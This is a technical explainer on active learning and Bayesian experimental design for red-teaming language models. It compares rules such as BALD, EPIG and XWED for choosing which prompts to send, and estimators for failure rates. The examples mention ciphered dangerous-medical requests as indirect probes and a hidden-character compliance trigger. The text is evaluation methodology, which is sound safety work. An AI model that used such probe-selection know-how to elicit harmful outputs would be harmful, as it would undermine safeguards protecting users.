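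The halfway setting is the joint optimum only when σ² is below 1/8. With more noise, splitting the effort is a bad way to learn about either unknown, and the joint score is highest at d = 0 and d = 1. These two settings tie, so the joint score gives the experimenter no reason to choose the design that is ideal for θ over the one that reveals nothing about it.

Feng and Marzouk's example is linear, but the same disagreement appears in nonlinear models. *Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for estimating the targeted score and applies it to a substance spreading from an unknown source. Huan and colleagues map the results for a single sensor in a unit square, where a current carries the substance towards the top right. The best position for locating the source is roughly 0.2 units from the centre. The best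 position for predicting the concentration at a particular place and later time is different, and it changes with the place being predicted.

The targeted score is harder to compute. Huan and colleagues explain that there is generally no simple formula for the distribution of the target quantity, even where one exists for the parameters, so the experimenter has to approximate it. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu, 2026) extends the approach by training a neural network to choose each step of an experiment from the results so far. The network is scored only on the parameters of interest, averaging over the others, which are called nuisance parameters. In one of the paper's simulations, the parameters of interest describe how fast a patient absorbs a drug. The best dosing schedule still depends on how fast the patient clears the drug, which suggests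 that nuisance parameters can be worth some attention.

A team can also choose experiments specifically to improve a decision. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) prove that the gradients their method follows are insensitive to parameter directions that don't affect the decision. In their tests on locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses, the range of nearly optimal designs was much wider than parameter information would suggest. Such a method has more freedom than BALD in choosing experiments, because many experiments that give different information about the parameters lead to equally good decisions.

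### One relevant cluster among 101

Suppose a red team sorts its prompts into 101 clusters by similarity. One cluster contains requests for dangerous medical advice, the only behaviour the team is investigating. The other 100 contain unrelated material such as riddles and invented languages. The judge gives each response a numerical harm score, and the surrogate's unknown parameters are the clusters' average scores.

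The team has some experience with medical prompts, so its prior variance for that cluster's average is 1. For each of the others it is 9. The averages are independent, and individual scores vary around their cluster's average with a variance of 1. For a cluster whose average has variance v, the BALD score is

½ log₂ (1 + v)

The BALD score is 0.50 bits for the relevant cluster and 1.66 bits for each irrelevant one. One label reduces the variance from v to v/(1 + v), so an irrelevant cluster's variance drops from 9 to 0.9 and its next score is 0.46, just below the relevant cluster's 0.50. A team that follows BALD therefore queries all 100 irrelevant clusters once before it sends any medical prompt.

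After 100 queries, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Queries to the relevant cluster | Variance left for the relevant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| BALD | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform random choice among clusters | about 1 on average | about 0.63 on average |
| Targeted rule | 100 | 0.0099 |

All 166 bits the BALD team has gained about its parameters are nuisance information, whereas the targeted team's 3.3 bits are all useful. The random figure is an average that includes the 37% of cases in which random choice misses the relevant cluster.

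BALD reaches the medical prompts on the 101st query, and the variance falls to 0.50. It then cycles through all the irrelevant clusters again before returning, so the relevant cluster gets one query in every 101. Ten medical prompts therefore take 1,010 queries, while a targeted rule needs ten. With BALD, the variance is lower than with random choice after 101 queries (0.50 against 0.63) but higher after 200 (0.50 against 0.43). In this example, BALD is roughly as good as random choice, and both are about a hundred times slower than the targeted rule.

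BALD wastes queries mainly because there are many irrelevant clusters. With only one, it would waste a single query before turning to the relevant cluster. It would then alternate between the two, and after 100 queries the relevant cluster's variance would be 0.0196, about twice what a targeted rule would leave. Raising the irrelevant variances from 9 to 900 would not change the order of the queries, because one label brings any such variance below 1. Prior knowledge about the relevant cluster makes the waste worse. If that cluster's variance had started at 0.1, the BALD team would have sent 1,000 irrelevant probes before the first medical one.

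### When an irrelevant prompt is the better probe

Suppose one of the 100 clusters contains medical requests written in a cipher. No real user writes this way, so these prompts are outside the target distribution. But the same weakness in the tested model may show up in both ciphered and plain medical requests, and the surrogate gives the averages of those two clusters a correlation of 0.8.

The average for the cipher cluster has a standard deviation of 3, and the average for the medical cluster has one of 1, so their covariance is 0.8 × 3 × 1 = 2.4. A label from the cipher cluster has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10. The squared correlation between that label and the medical average is 2.4²/10, or 0.576, and the information about the medical average is

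−½ log₂ (1 − 0.576) = 0.62 bits

A direct query on a medical prompt gives 0.50. The cipher prompt is the better probe even though it is never a prompt of interest, because the tested model's behaviour on ciphers varies more and is easier to distinguish from the noise. It loses this advantage if the correlation is below about 0.75.

Of the cipher probe's 1.66 bits, 0.62 now concern the target and 1.04 are nuisance information. BALD still gives it the same score as the 99 irrelevant clusters. The BALD team will reach it at some point in its first 100 queries, which will accidentally reduce the medical variance to 0.42. EPIG ranks it first from the start, with 0.25 bits for the cipher probe, 0.21 for a medical prompt and zero for everything else. These figures are lower than 0.62 and 0.50 because EPIG measures information about one noisy future score, but the order is the same.

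The cipher prompt is worth sending only once. After that, a direct query would give 0.26 bits about the medical average, and another cipher prompt would give 0.05. Because the correlation is imperfect, cipher prompts alone can't reduce the medical variance below 0.36, however many the team sends. A targeted rule switches to direct queries automatically because the team recalculates the scores after each verdict.

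### Why filtering out odd prompts is not enough

If the team could recognize the strange prompts, it could delete them and run BALD on the rest. This would work perfectly in the example with 100 unrelated clusters. But Bickford Smith and colleagues doubt that a team can usually judge the relevance of each input before it has any labels. They note that when inputs have many dimensions, as text and images do, it can be surprisingly hard to detect unrepresentative ones by how improbable they are, even with a good sample of target inputs.

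Improbable inputs, like the cipher prompts, can also be useful. Deleting those prompts would make little difference in the example, because the team can send as many medical prompts as it likes and would reach a variance of 0.0099 after 100 queries either way. The loss is serious when the team cannot query the target inputs. Kirsch and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where researchers might care about complex human proteins but only be able to crystallize simpler ones. A filter that kept only target-like inputs would leave them nothing to measure.

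The 100 irrelevant clusters could just as easily contain ordinary prompts, such as recipes and travel questions, which no test for oddness would remove. BALD can also select poor probes when the pool comes from exactly the right distribution. In the simple regression that Kirsch and colleagues plot, the score keeps rising with distance from the labelled data. A larger pool contains more extreme inputs, so the team's choices move further from typical inputs as the pool grows, even though the distribution stays the same.

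Targeted rules can also fail if the surrogate is wrong. Suppose the surrogate assumes a correlation of 0.8 between behaviour on ciphers and behaviour on plain medical requests, but the two are in fact unrelated. After one cipher query, the surrogate's variance for the medical average is 0.42, but the expected squared error has risen from 1 to 1.58 because the team has adjusted its estimate in response to an irrelevant number. A direct query would have reduced the error to 0.50 whatever the correlation. A team that relies on indirect probes should therefore use some queries on the target prompts themselves to check that the connection is real.

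### When the two approaches agree

BALD and a targeted rule choose the same probe whenever nuisance information does not change the ranking. The simplest case is a pool where every probe carries the same amount of nuisance information, which may be zero. If the pool contained only the medical cluster, BALD would be a targeted rule.

They also agree when the target quantity determines all the parameters that affect labels. If the correlation between the cipher and medical clusters were exactly 1, knowing either average would determine the other, and all 1.66 bits from the cipher probe would be about medical prompts. Bickford Smith and colleagues say that parameters and predictions are tightly linked in linear models, so learning the parameters typically improves predictions across the board. This holds when the predictions use all the parameters, but in the surrogate with 101 clusters, which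 is also linear, predictions about medical prompts use only one of the 101 averages.

Kirsch and colleagues expect little difference between the rules in two further situations. In the first, most of the difficulty is in learning a general skill that almost any input helps to teach, such as recognizing basic shapes in images. In the second, designers have fitted the model so closely to its task that few of its parameters are irrelevant. A red team would be in the first situation if most of a model's failures came from one general tendency, such as obeying any instruction phrased confidently enough. The verdict on almost any probe would then help predict how the model handles medical prompts too. If the failures are specific to particular topics and formats, the pool is more like the 101 clusters.

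## Did BALD waste labels in active-learning experiments?

In several published experiments, models trained on labelled examples chosen by BALD were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen examples, and in one experiment they were far less accurate. Some of these failures came from irrelevant inputs, and others from questions the model could not learn, unreliable uncertainty estimates or batches of near-duplicates. On some datasets, though, BALD clearly beat random choice.

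All of these experiments use *active learning*, in which an algorithm picks the inputs whose labels a model is trained on. The researchers usually take a dataset with known labels, hide most of them, and reveal a label each time the algorithm picks an input. They retrain the model as labels come in and measure its accuracy on separate test inputs. A red team's surrogate is trained the same way, so accuracy in these experiments corresponds to how well a surrogate would predict verdicts on target prompts, not to how many harmful responses a team would find.

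### Distant inputs in a large pool

BALD's worst result came on artificial data. In their 2023 paper, Bickford Smith and colleagues gave two-dimensional points one of two labels, depending mainly on which side of a curve each point fell. The model was a Gaussian process that started with two labelled points from each class and had a budget of 50 labels. They ran each selection rule 100 times on a pool of 100,000 points. BALD did far worse than random choice, while EPIG, which scores a query by the information it gives about a random target label, performed well. BALD's accuracy was also lower with larger pools.

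The pool came from the same distribution as the test points, but that distribution has heavy tails. Half of the points lie within about 1.1 units of the centre, but a few are very far out. The chance that a point is more than r units from the centre is

(1 + r²/4)^(−5/2)

Multiplying this by the size of the pool gives the expected number of distant points:

| Pool size | Expected points more than 5 units out | Distance that one point is expected to exceed |
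|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 71 | 12.5 |
| 100,000 | 707 | 19.9 |

In this Gaussian process, the correlation between the function's values at two points d units apart is e^(−d²/2), which is about four in a million at five units. A point that is five units from every labelled point therefore has a BALD score of about 0.69 bits, close to the model's maximum. Labelling it gives almost no information about the centre, where most of the test points are. A pool of 100 contains about one such point, so BALD soon runs out of them. A pool of 100,000 contains about 700, so BALD could use all 50 labels on them.

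A red team could have the same problem with a large pool of real user conversations, because the pool would include the strangest things users type. The problem would be less serious with a surrogate that compares prompts by meaning, because it may learn something about ordinary prompts from odd ones.

### Public datasets and mixed pools

The results on real data were less extreme: EPIG clearly beat BALD in some comparisons and matched it in others. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested the rules on three classification problems from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, using telescope readings with two classes, satellite images with six and speech recordings with eleven. They gave each rule 300 labels and repeated every run 20 times. They used both a small neural network with dropout and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree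 served as one sample model.

On two of the three problems, the pool had the same distribution as the test data. On the third, which used telescope readings, one class made up 35% of the pool. The dataset's documentation says this class is the majority in reality, so the researchers made it 75% of the test set. A red team's pool can be unbalanced in a similar way if it contains far more jailbreak attempts than real users would send.

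The most direct test of irrelevant inputs used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The researchers built three pools from it and again allowed 300 labels and 20 runs:

| Version | Images in the pool | How the pool differs from the test set | EPIG's lead over BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 40,000 | Both contain all ten digits in about equal numbers | Clear |
| Unbalanced | 22,000 | Digits 0 to 4 are 9% of the pool and about half of the test set | Clear |
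| Redundant | 40,000 | 80% of the pool is digits that never appear in the test set | Largest |

In the redundant version, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, and every other digit had the label "neither". Random choice would use about 240 of the 300 labels on these other digits. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice on all three pools. Its lead over BALD was by far the largest on the redundant pool, as one would expect if BALD wastes labels on nuisance information. An earlier workshop paper, *Active Learning under Pool Set Distribution Shift and Noisy Data*, also reported that BALD "gets stuck" on junk data unrelated to the task.

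EPIG also outperformed BALD on the curated pool, where every image shows one of the digits in the test, so irrelevant classes can't be the whole explanation. BALD may have been choosing unusual handwriting, much as it chose distant points in the artificial data. In all of these runs, EPIG also used a sample of unlabelled target inputs, which BALD does not use.

The models behind these results are now dated. The digit classifier was a small network trained from scratch, starting with about two labelled images per class. A surrogate built in 2026 would normally start from features already learned by a large model, and the 2024 experiments described below suggest that this makes a difference.

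### Questions that the model could not learn

In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight acquisition rules on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about a picture. They used five models and four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. BALD did not reliably beat random choice on any dataset, and it sometimes did worse. The other rules did no better, except that one had a slight advantage with one model on one small dataset.

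To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. For 25 to 30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout training. They read 100 of these questions from each of two datasets and found that all of them fell into a few groups. Some required reading text in the image or knowing facts the image did not show. Others took several steps of reasoning or had more than one right answer, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several objects. BALD selected many of these hard questions early and moved to easier ones only when the hard ones were running out.

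Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the hard questions from the pool and ran the rules again. Removing 10% of the pool helped a little and removing 25% helped more. When they removed 50%, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy.

The researchers needed the correct answers to decide which questions to remove, so a team without labels couldn't do the same. They also removed more than the hard questions. If hard questions made up at most 30% of the pool, at least 40% of the questions in the largest cut weren't hard. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from other changes to the pool.

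Bickford Smith and colleagues correctly cite this study as evidence that BALD does badly on uncurated pools. But the hard questions were an ordinary part of the task, and a perfect model would have needed to answer them, so the target distribution alone gave no reason to avoid them. BALD did badly because the models kept disagreeing about questions that more labels did not help them answer. With an exact posterior and a suitable model, that disagreement would have shrunk as labels arrived.

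A red team would face this problem if some failures depended on a detail missing from its surrogate's features. Suppose the tested model complies with a request only when the prompt contains a particular invisible character, and the features omit that character. The verdicts would then look random given those features. If the surrogate's sample models kept disagreeing about such prompts, BALD would keep choosing them. Better features would help, but restricting the pool to realistic prompts would not.

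These groups of hard questions are out of date because current models can easily read text in a photograph, but the same problem can occur with any surrogate that is too simple for its task.

### Pools on which BALD beat random choice

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) changed the model as well as the rule. They first trained an *encoder*, a network that turns an input into a list of features, on unlabelled images. They then froze the encoder and trained only a small classifier on top, using labels for inputs that an acquisition rule chose. They call this model semi-supervised because it learns from both unlabelled and labelled data. It was more accurate than a network trained on labelled data alone.

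The experiments used MNIST, simple black-and-white shapes and small colour photographs, with 300 labels and 20 runs each. BALD did not consistently beat random choice, while EPIG did. On MNIST, EPIG's advantage over random choice was fairly stable across four combinations of encoder and classifier, but BALD beat random choice convincingly in only two. Whether BALD helped therefore depended on the details of the model, which a red team would have to choose before knowing how well they work.

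However, BALD and EPIG both beat random choice by especially large margins on the pools where BALD should have done worst. These pools came from a repeat of the redundant MNIST test and a similar new test with photographs, where the task was to tell cats from dogs and eight of the ten classes in the pool were irrelevant.

One reason is that random choice does badly when four-fifths of the pool is irrelevant. Another is probably that all the irrelevant classes shared a single label, "other". With good features, a classifier can learn to recognize "other" from a few examples, and most of the remaining disagreement is then about cats and dogs. An irrelevant pool wastes many labels only if the surrogate has a lot to learn about it, as in the example with 101 clusters, where every irrelevant cluster had its own unknown average and BALD had to learn each one separately.

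BALD may waste few red-team queries on irrelevant prompts if the surrogate starts with good features and the judge labels nearly all of those prompts "harmless". It will waste many more if the judge's verdicts on them vary unpredictably.

A larger test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, supports the same conclusion. The researchers merged 253 of the categories into ten groups, such as birds and boats, and labeled the other 747 "other". The pool had the same number of images from each original category, so about 75% of it was "other". With a budget of 1,000 labels, BALD and EPIG both chose fewer "other" images than random choice did, and EPIG improved accuracy over random choice by a particularly large amount. Here the test set did include a few "other" images, so learning to recognize them had some value.

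Freezing the encoder also made EPIG faster. On the small colour photographs, choosing a label and updating the model took 29 seconds per step, compared with about 42 minutes for the network trained on labels alone. The faster version would be practical for a red team that waits seconds for each response.

Earlier studies of BALD in semi-supervised models had mixed results. According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, some of the most positive results came from language. BALD did well on social-media posts (Burkhardt et al., 2018), sentence classification and relation extraction (Seo et al., 2022), and a range of text-classification tasks (Osband et al., 2023). But Gleave and Irving (2022) tried several rules on text classification, and none did better than random choice. In image classification, four studies between 2018 and 2023 found that BALD sometimes did better than random choice and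 sometimes worse.

The choice of pool may explain some of this disagreement. Many of the studies used curated datasets in which nearly every input is useful, so random selection is hard to beat. Their results can make active learning look less useful than it would be on the messy pools that red teams have.

### Poor posteriors and small budgets

Some of these experiments used very rough posteriors. In the 2024 tests on MNIST, shapes and small photographs, the classifier on top of the encoder was usually a random forest. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that with a random forest, BALD is equivalent to choosing the input with the highest predictive entropy. Each fully grown tree normally predicts with complete certainty, so the average entropy of the trees' predictions, which BALD subtracts, is zero. The score then doesn't separate reducible uncertainty from chance.

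Some of BALD's poor results in that study may therefore come from the random forest. The forest is unlikely to be the only cause, since EPIG used the same trees and reliably beat random choice. At least part of the difference between BALD and EPIG must come from their rules for choosing which points to label.

BALD can also waste labels because its score assumes that the model will make an exact Bayesian update on each new label. In practice, researchers usually retrain the network by gradient descent, which can change its predictions quite differently, so a label that should have been informative may teach the model little. Bickford Smith and colleagues froze their encoder partly because a small classifier is easier to update properly.

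Posteriors are least reliable at the start, when there are few labels. *Uncertainty Herding* (Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland, 2024) describes earlier studies in which uncertainty-based rules did much worse than random choice on small budgets, presumably because the model's uncertainty estimates were still poor. Rules that pick typical inputs from across the pool worked better at first, but fell behind the uncertainty-based rules once there were enough labels.

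Bae and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method scores a set of inputs by how much of the pool's uncertainty lies close to it. When there are few labels, they adjust the model's confidence to match its accuracy, which makes its uncertainty almost equal across inputs, so the method spreads its choices across the pool. As labels accumulate, differences in uncertainty matter more, and the method treats each label as covering a smaller area. On five image benchmarks, the method matched or beat the best existing methods in nearly every case, with small and large budgets.

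A red team with a few hundred queries may use much of its budget in this early phase, so it has good reason not to rely on BALD scores from the start. But spreading queries evenly across the pool only makes sense if most of the prompts are relevant. If 80% are junk, a rule that covers the pool well will use many of its queries on junk.

### Noise and near-duplicates in batches

Teams often choose many inputs at once, because retraining after every label is slow. The simplest way is to take the inputs with the highest BALD scores. But similar inputs have similar scores, so the batch can fill up with near-copies that provide the same information, which wastes labels even if every input is relevant.

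Redundant batches could have affected the results on visual question answering, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. Karamcheti and colleagues chose 10% of the pool at a time, which meant 90,000 questions per batch on the largest dataset. They also tested a rule designed to choose varied inputs, and it did no better than random choice where they could run it.

BatchBALD (Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) extends BALD to avoid near-duplicates by scoring the information that all the labels in a batch give together. Ober, Power and colleagues (2025) show in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* that it can still choose them. In their small example, BatchBALD's highest-scoring batch of two was the same point twice. They attribute this to confusion between reducible uncertainty and chance, because the point was in a region where labels were noisy.

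Repeating a noisy probe gives nearly as much information as sending it the first time, provided the outcome is freshly random each time. The earlier probe had a 0.70 chance of harm under hypothesis A and 0.30 under hypothesis B. Its first verdict gives 0.12 bits about which hypothesis is true, and a second verdict gives another 0.10. With the cleaner fiction probe, the information falls from 0.71 bits to 0.17. This matters for red teaming because a language model's responses usually are freshly random, whereas a photograph in a dataset has the same label however often the researcher looks it up.

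Ober and colleagues propose choosing the batch whose predicted probabilities are jointly most uncertain, instead of the batch whose labels are most informative. They compared this with BatchBALD on small colour photographs, using batches of 1, 10 and 50. Their rule gave slightly higher accuracy even when it chose one image at a time, and with larger batches it was also much faster. They used only one dataset, repeated each experiment only five times, and didn't include irrelevant inputs.

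### A 2025 comparison with Gaussian processes

In *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) compared BALD with a prediction-oriented rule. They trained Gaussian processes to learn a numerical function from four batches of 16 noisy measurements, and repeated each task 100 times. No query was off-target, because they tested accuracy at points spread evenly over the same region from which the rules could choose.

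The parameters θ in this study were not the unknown function itself, as in the artificial example with distant points, but a short list of settings, including the amount of noise and a *lengthscale* for each input dimension. A lengthscale is how far one must move along a dimension before the function changes noticeably, so a dimension with a very long lengthscale hardly matters.

BALD chose measurements that would reveal these settings. It tended to line up its queries along the axes and could repeat a query to estimate the measurement noise. The resulting models gave good uncertainty estimates, but their average predictions were relatively inaccurate because the queries left parts of the region unexplored. The prediction-oriented rule, which minimizes the average variance of the predictions, led to more accurate average predictions but worse uncertainty estimates. Random choice did markedly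 worse overall than the active-learning methods.

Hvarfner and colleagues then combined the two aims in a rule called HIPE, which adds an EPIG term to a weighted BALD term:

HIPE = EPIG term + β × BALD term

The weight β is the average information that the settings give about a target value. The more that knowing the settings would help with predictions, the more weight the rule gives to learning them. If it would not help at all, β is zero and the BALD term disappears. HIPE was the only method that consistently ranked in the top two for both accuracy and uncertainty estimation.

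One of the tasks shows why the settings can be worth learning. The researchers added six dummy inputs, which had no effect, to a function of six inputs. A model that learns the lengthscales can learn which inputs to ignore, and this improves all its predictions. Learning which features of a prompt affect the verdict is a similar job for a red-teaming surrogate. BALD's weakness in this experiment was that it prioritized learning the settings at the expense of everything else.

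### What active-learning benchmarks measure

Researchers often use active learning to test whether a method's uncertainty estimates are good. In 2026, Paplhám and colleagues examined what such a test measures. The usual score is the retrained model's accuracy, averaged over the rounds of labelling. The best single query by this standard is the one whose label would most reduce the retrained model's error over all test inputs. A high BALD score instead indicates that the current model may be wrong about one input. The model can be badly wrong about an input that almost never occurs, and correcting that mistake would hardly change its average accuracy.

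They tested how much this matters on image datasets with several human labels per image, where they could calculate the model's true regret (its error beyond that of the best possible predictor). They used this regret, which BALD can only estimate, to choose which images to label.

Even this ideal score, true regret, was often no better than random choice. On the harder image datasets, it lowered the benchmark score by a median of 4.0% compared with random choice when the models learned from one label per image, and by 0.2% when they learned from the full spread of answers. For estimating people's ages from photographs, it reduced the error by 7.5% and 2.8% in the same two conditions. On both kinds of data, ordinary scores such as predictive entropy generally chose better labels than true regret did.

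A better posterior would therefore not necessarily fix BALD, because you can know exactly where the current model is wrong without knowing which label would improve it most, even when the pool and test set have the same distribution.

The same gap appears in comparisons between methods. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty twice, by their results in active learning and by how well they identified inputs with high regret. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 on the small photographs, a median of −0.06 on the harder datasets and −0.08 on the age estimates. A red team that picks its surrogate from an active-learning leaderboard will learn how quickly the surrogate improves with more labels, but very little about how well it identifies its current wrong predictions.

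## Does BALD waste labels when a fixed model is being evaluated?

BALD can waste labels in evaluation too, but how much it wastes depends on how the tester turns the labels into an estimate. In a 2022 experiment with a digit classifier, BALD started more slowly than a rule designed for evaluation and later caught up with it. With a different estimator, BALD was no better than random sampling.

Evaluation is closer to red teaming than training is, because an evaluator uses labels to measure how well a fixed model performs rather than to improve it. The labels train only the surrogate.

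### Active testing

*Active testing* means choosing which inputs to label so that a few labels give a good estimate of a fixed model's average loss. The loss measures how bad an output is, as log loss does for a classifier. For a red team, the loss could be 1 when the judge labels a response harmful and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the failure rate.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual setting. The tester has a pool of N inputs from the test distribution and can run the tested model on any of them. Correct answers are expensive, so the tester can get them for only M of the inputs. For example, a hospital might have a classifier's output for 60,000 x-rays but be able to pay a radiologist to read only 200.

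The simplest method is to label a random sample and average the losses. The estimate is right on average but imprecise when M is small. If a model fails on 10% of inputs, an estimate from 100 random labels has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

An acquisition rule can do better, but a plain average of the losses it samples is misleading. For example, a rule that favours inputs where the model fails makes the model look worse than it is. A red team has the same problem if it lets BALD choose its probes and reports the share that produce harmful responses as the failure rate. Testers can correct for this by reweighting the sampled losses or by averaging a surrogate's predictions over the whole pool.

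### Reweighting the sampled losses

The *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, gives each sampled loss a weight that depends on how likely the tester was to pick that input. With L₁ to L_M for the sampled losses, the estimate is

LURE = (v₁L₁ + v₂L₂ + … + v_M L_M) / M

and the weight for the m-th choice is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Here q_m is the tester's probability of picking that input from the N − m + 1 that remained. Under random sampling, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the budget, an input that was twice as likely to be picked as under random sampling gets a weight of about ½, and one that was a tenth as likely gets a weight of about 10.

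The weights keep the estimate unbiased as long as every input has some chance of selection. The tester therefore draws inputs with probability proportional to their BALD scores, rather than always taking the input with the highest score.

Unbiased estimates can still be far from the truth on any one run. Suppose that in a large pool, half of the inputs have a loss of 1 and the other half a loss of 3, so the average is 2. The precision depends on how often the tester picks the inputs with high loss:

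| Share of picks with high loss | Weighted loss when the loss is 1 | Weighted loss when the loss is 3 | Variance per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random sampling) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 75% (in proportion to loss) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 6 | 5.33 |

If the tester samples inputs in proportion to their loss, every weighted loss equals the true average, so a single label is enough. A tester who favours low-loss inputs needs more than five times as many labels as with random sampling to reach the same precision.

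In practice the tester doesn't know the losses in advance. The surrogate predicts how likely each answer is to be correct, and the tester combines these predictions with the tested model's output to get an *expected loss* for each input. According to Kossen and colleagues, the best choice for LURE is to sample inputs in proportion to their true expected loss.

### Averaging predicted losses

Kossen and colleagues propose a different estimator, the *active surrogate estimator*, or ASE. The tester uses labels only to train the surrogate, which then predicts a loss for every input in the pool, labelled or not. The estimate is the average prediction:

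ASE = (1/N) × sum over the pool of the expected loss under the surrogate

If a red team's surrogate gives 900 prompts a 2% chance of a harmful response and another 100 a 60% chance, the ASE estimate of the failure rate is 7.8%.

ASE has no sampling weights, so the tester can choose inputs to label in any way, including always picking the one with the highest score. Each new label can also improve the predictions for the whole pool, whereas LURE's early weights stay fixed even if the surrogate was poor when the tester chose those inputs. Noisy labels also do less harm, because the surrogate can average over the noise.

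The drawback is that ASE's estimate depends on how good the surrogate is. Unlike LURE, ASE is biased when the surrogate is bad. Kossen and colleagues checked where ASE's error came from at the start of their digit experiment. The finite size of the pool and the limits of the surrogate's design each contributed well under 0.1%, so nearly all of the error came from imperfect training.

The surrogate must also be separate from the tested model, because a model used to predict its own mistakes would miss the ones it makes with confidence.

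### Weighting disagreement by loss

BALD takes no account of the tested model's output or of the loss, so it can't tell which uncertainties affect the estimate. Kossen and colleagues therefore designed XWED, short for expected weighted disagreement. The BALD score is a sum with one term for each possible label y:

b(y) = −p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y) + average over θ of p_θ(y) log₂ p_θ(y)

Here p_θ(y) is the probability of label y under one setting of the surrogate's parameters, and p̄(y) is the average over settings. XWED multiplies each term by L(y), the loss that the tested model would incur if y were the correct label:

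BALD = sum over y of b(y)

XWED = sum over y of L(y) × b(y)

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 7. Half of the surrogate's sample models give "1" a probability of 0.95 and "7" a probability of 0.05, and the other half give the reverse. The BALD score is 0.71 bits, with 0.36 from each label. The tested model was trained without any 7s, and it gives "1" a probability of 0.99 and "7" a probability of 0.001. Its log loss is about 0.01 bits if the digit is a 1 and about 10 bits if it is a 7, which makes the XWED score 3.56.

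Another digit could be a 3 or a 5, and the surrogate's sample models are split in the same way. The tested model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit whichever is correct. The BALD score is still 0.71, but the XWED score falls to 0.71, a fifth of its value for the previous digit.

This second digit also shows a weakness in XWED. The tester already knows that the loss on that image is 1 bit, so the label would add no information about the loss. XWED still gives the image a positive score because it multiplies disagreement by the size of the loss, without accounting for uncertainty about the loss.

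XWED also scores each input separately. An input unlike anything else in the pool can score as highly as one that resembles thousands of others, even though labelling the unusual input improves only one of the N predictions in the average. In the earlier example with harmful requests framed as fiction and prompts made of random characters, BALD scored the random characters higher, at 0.92 bits to 0.71. With a loss of 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, XWED also scores them higher, at 0.46 to 0.36. XWED is better suited to evaluation than BALD, but unlike EPIG, it doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant prompts.

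### A classifier that had never seen a seven

Kossen and colleagues tested these rules on a classifier trained on 2,000 handwritten digits with all the sevens removed. The pool held 60,000 images, with sevens in their normal proportion. The classifier got about 14% of them wrong. Sevens make up roughly a tenth of the pool, so they account for most of these errors but not all. The surrogate was a Bayesian neural network that started with the same training images and learned from the new labels at regular intervals. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times and measured the squared error of the estimated average loss.

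With ASE, XWED gave the best estimates. BALD reduced the error much more slowly at first, then caught up. The researchers attribute this slow start to BALD not targeting the images that would improve the estimate most. XWED concentrated on sevens early and moved on once the surrogate had learned to predict their loss. The other rules either favoured sevens throughout or never did.

Sampling by expected loss favoured sevens throughout. It did well early on, but the tested model's loss on sevens stays high however much the surrogate learns about them, so the rule kept selecting sevens and the surrogate stopped improving on the other digits. XWED avoids this because its score falls as the sample models' predictions converge.

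BALD's recovery makes sense because every image in the pool counted equally towards the average loss, so whatever the surrogate learned about any digit would eventually help. BALD chose its labels in a poor order, but few were useless. A pool with a large share of prompts outside the target distribution would be a much harder test.

BALD with ASE also beat random sampling, but the random baseline used a plain average of the sampled losses, and the comparison did not include ASE with randomly chosen labels. The advantage could therefore come mostly from the surrogate, which would have helped with almost any reasonable set of labels.

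With LURE, sampling in proportion to BALD scores produced estimates that varied so much from run to run that they no longer beat plain random sampling. XWED failed in the same way. Of the rules tested, only expected loss worked well with LURE.

The reason is that BALD subtracts uncertainty due to chance, but chance still contributes to the tested model's loss. If all the sample models agree that a smudged digit is equally likely to be a 3 or a 5, its BALD score is zero, but the tested model's expected log loss is at least 1 bit. With LURE, the tester needs to sample such images often, but BALD makes them very unlikely choices. When one is chosen, LURE gives its large loss a large weight, as in the bottom row of the table above.

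A red team that used LURE to estimate a failure rate would face the same conflict. The earlier probe, which has a 0.95 chance of harm under both hypotheses, counts as almost a full failure in the average, but a team that sampled by BALD would almost never send it. With ASE, skipping the probe doesn't matter, because the surrogate counts it as 0.95 of a failure whether or not the team sends it.

### When the choice of labels makes no difference

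Kossen and colleagues also evaluated larger image classifiers with no shift between the training and test data. The surrogate was an ensemble trained on the same 40,000 images as the tested model, and the budget was 50 labels from a pool of 2,000. Because 50 more labels made no noticeable difference to the ensemble, the researchers left it fixed. ASE therefore used no test labels, but still had much lower errors than LURE with up to 50 labels. Since ASE's estimate didn't depend on test labels, no acquisition rule could waste them here.

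Neither estimator could beat random sampling on the missing sevens unless the surrogate was retrained. A red team is more likely to be in this position, because its probes differ on purpose from ordinary inputs and it seldom has tens of thousands of relevant verdicts to start from.

### Expected loss with language models

Retraining a surrogate after every few labels takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* avoids this retraining by putting a few labelled examples, usually 50, into the surrogate's prompt and then leaving the surrogate unchanged. The researchers estimated the log loss of Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of financial news, subjectivity and hate speech. They used LURE and sampled by expected loss, which here measures how much the surrogate's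 predictions differ from the tested model's.

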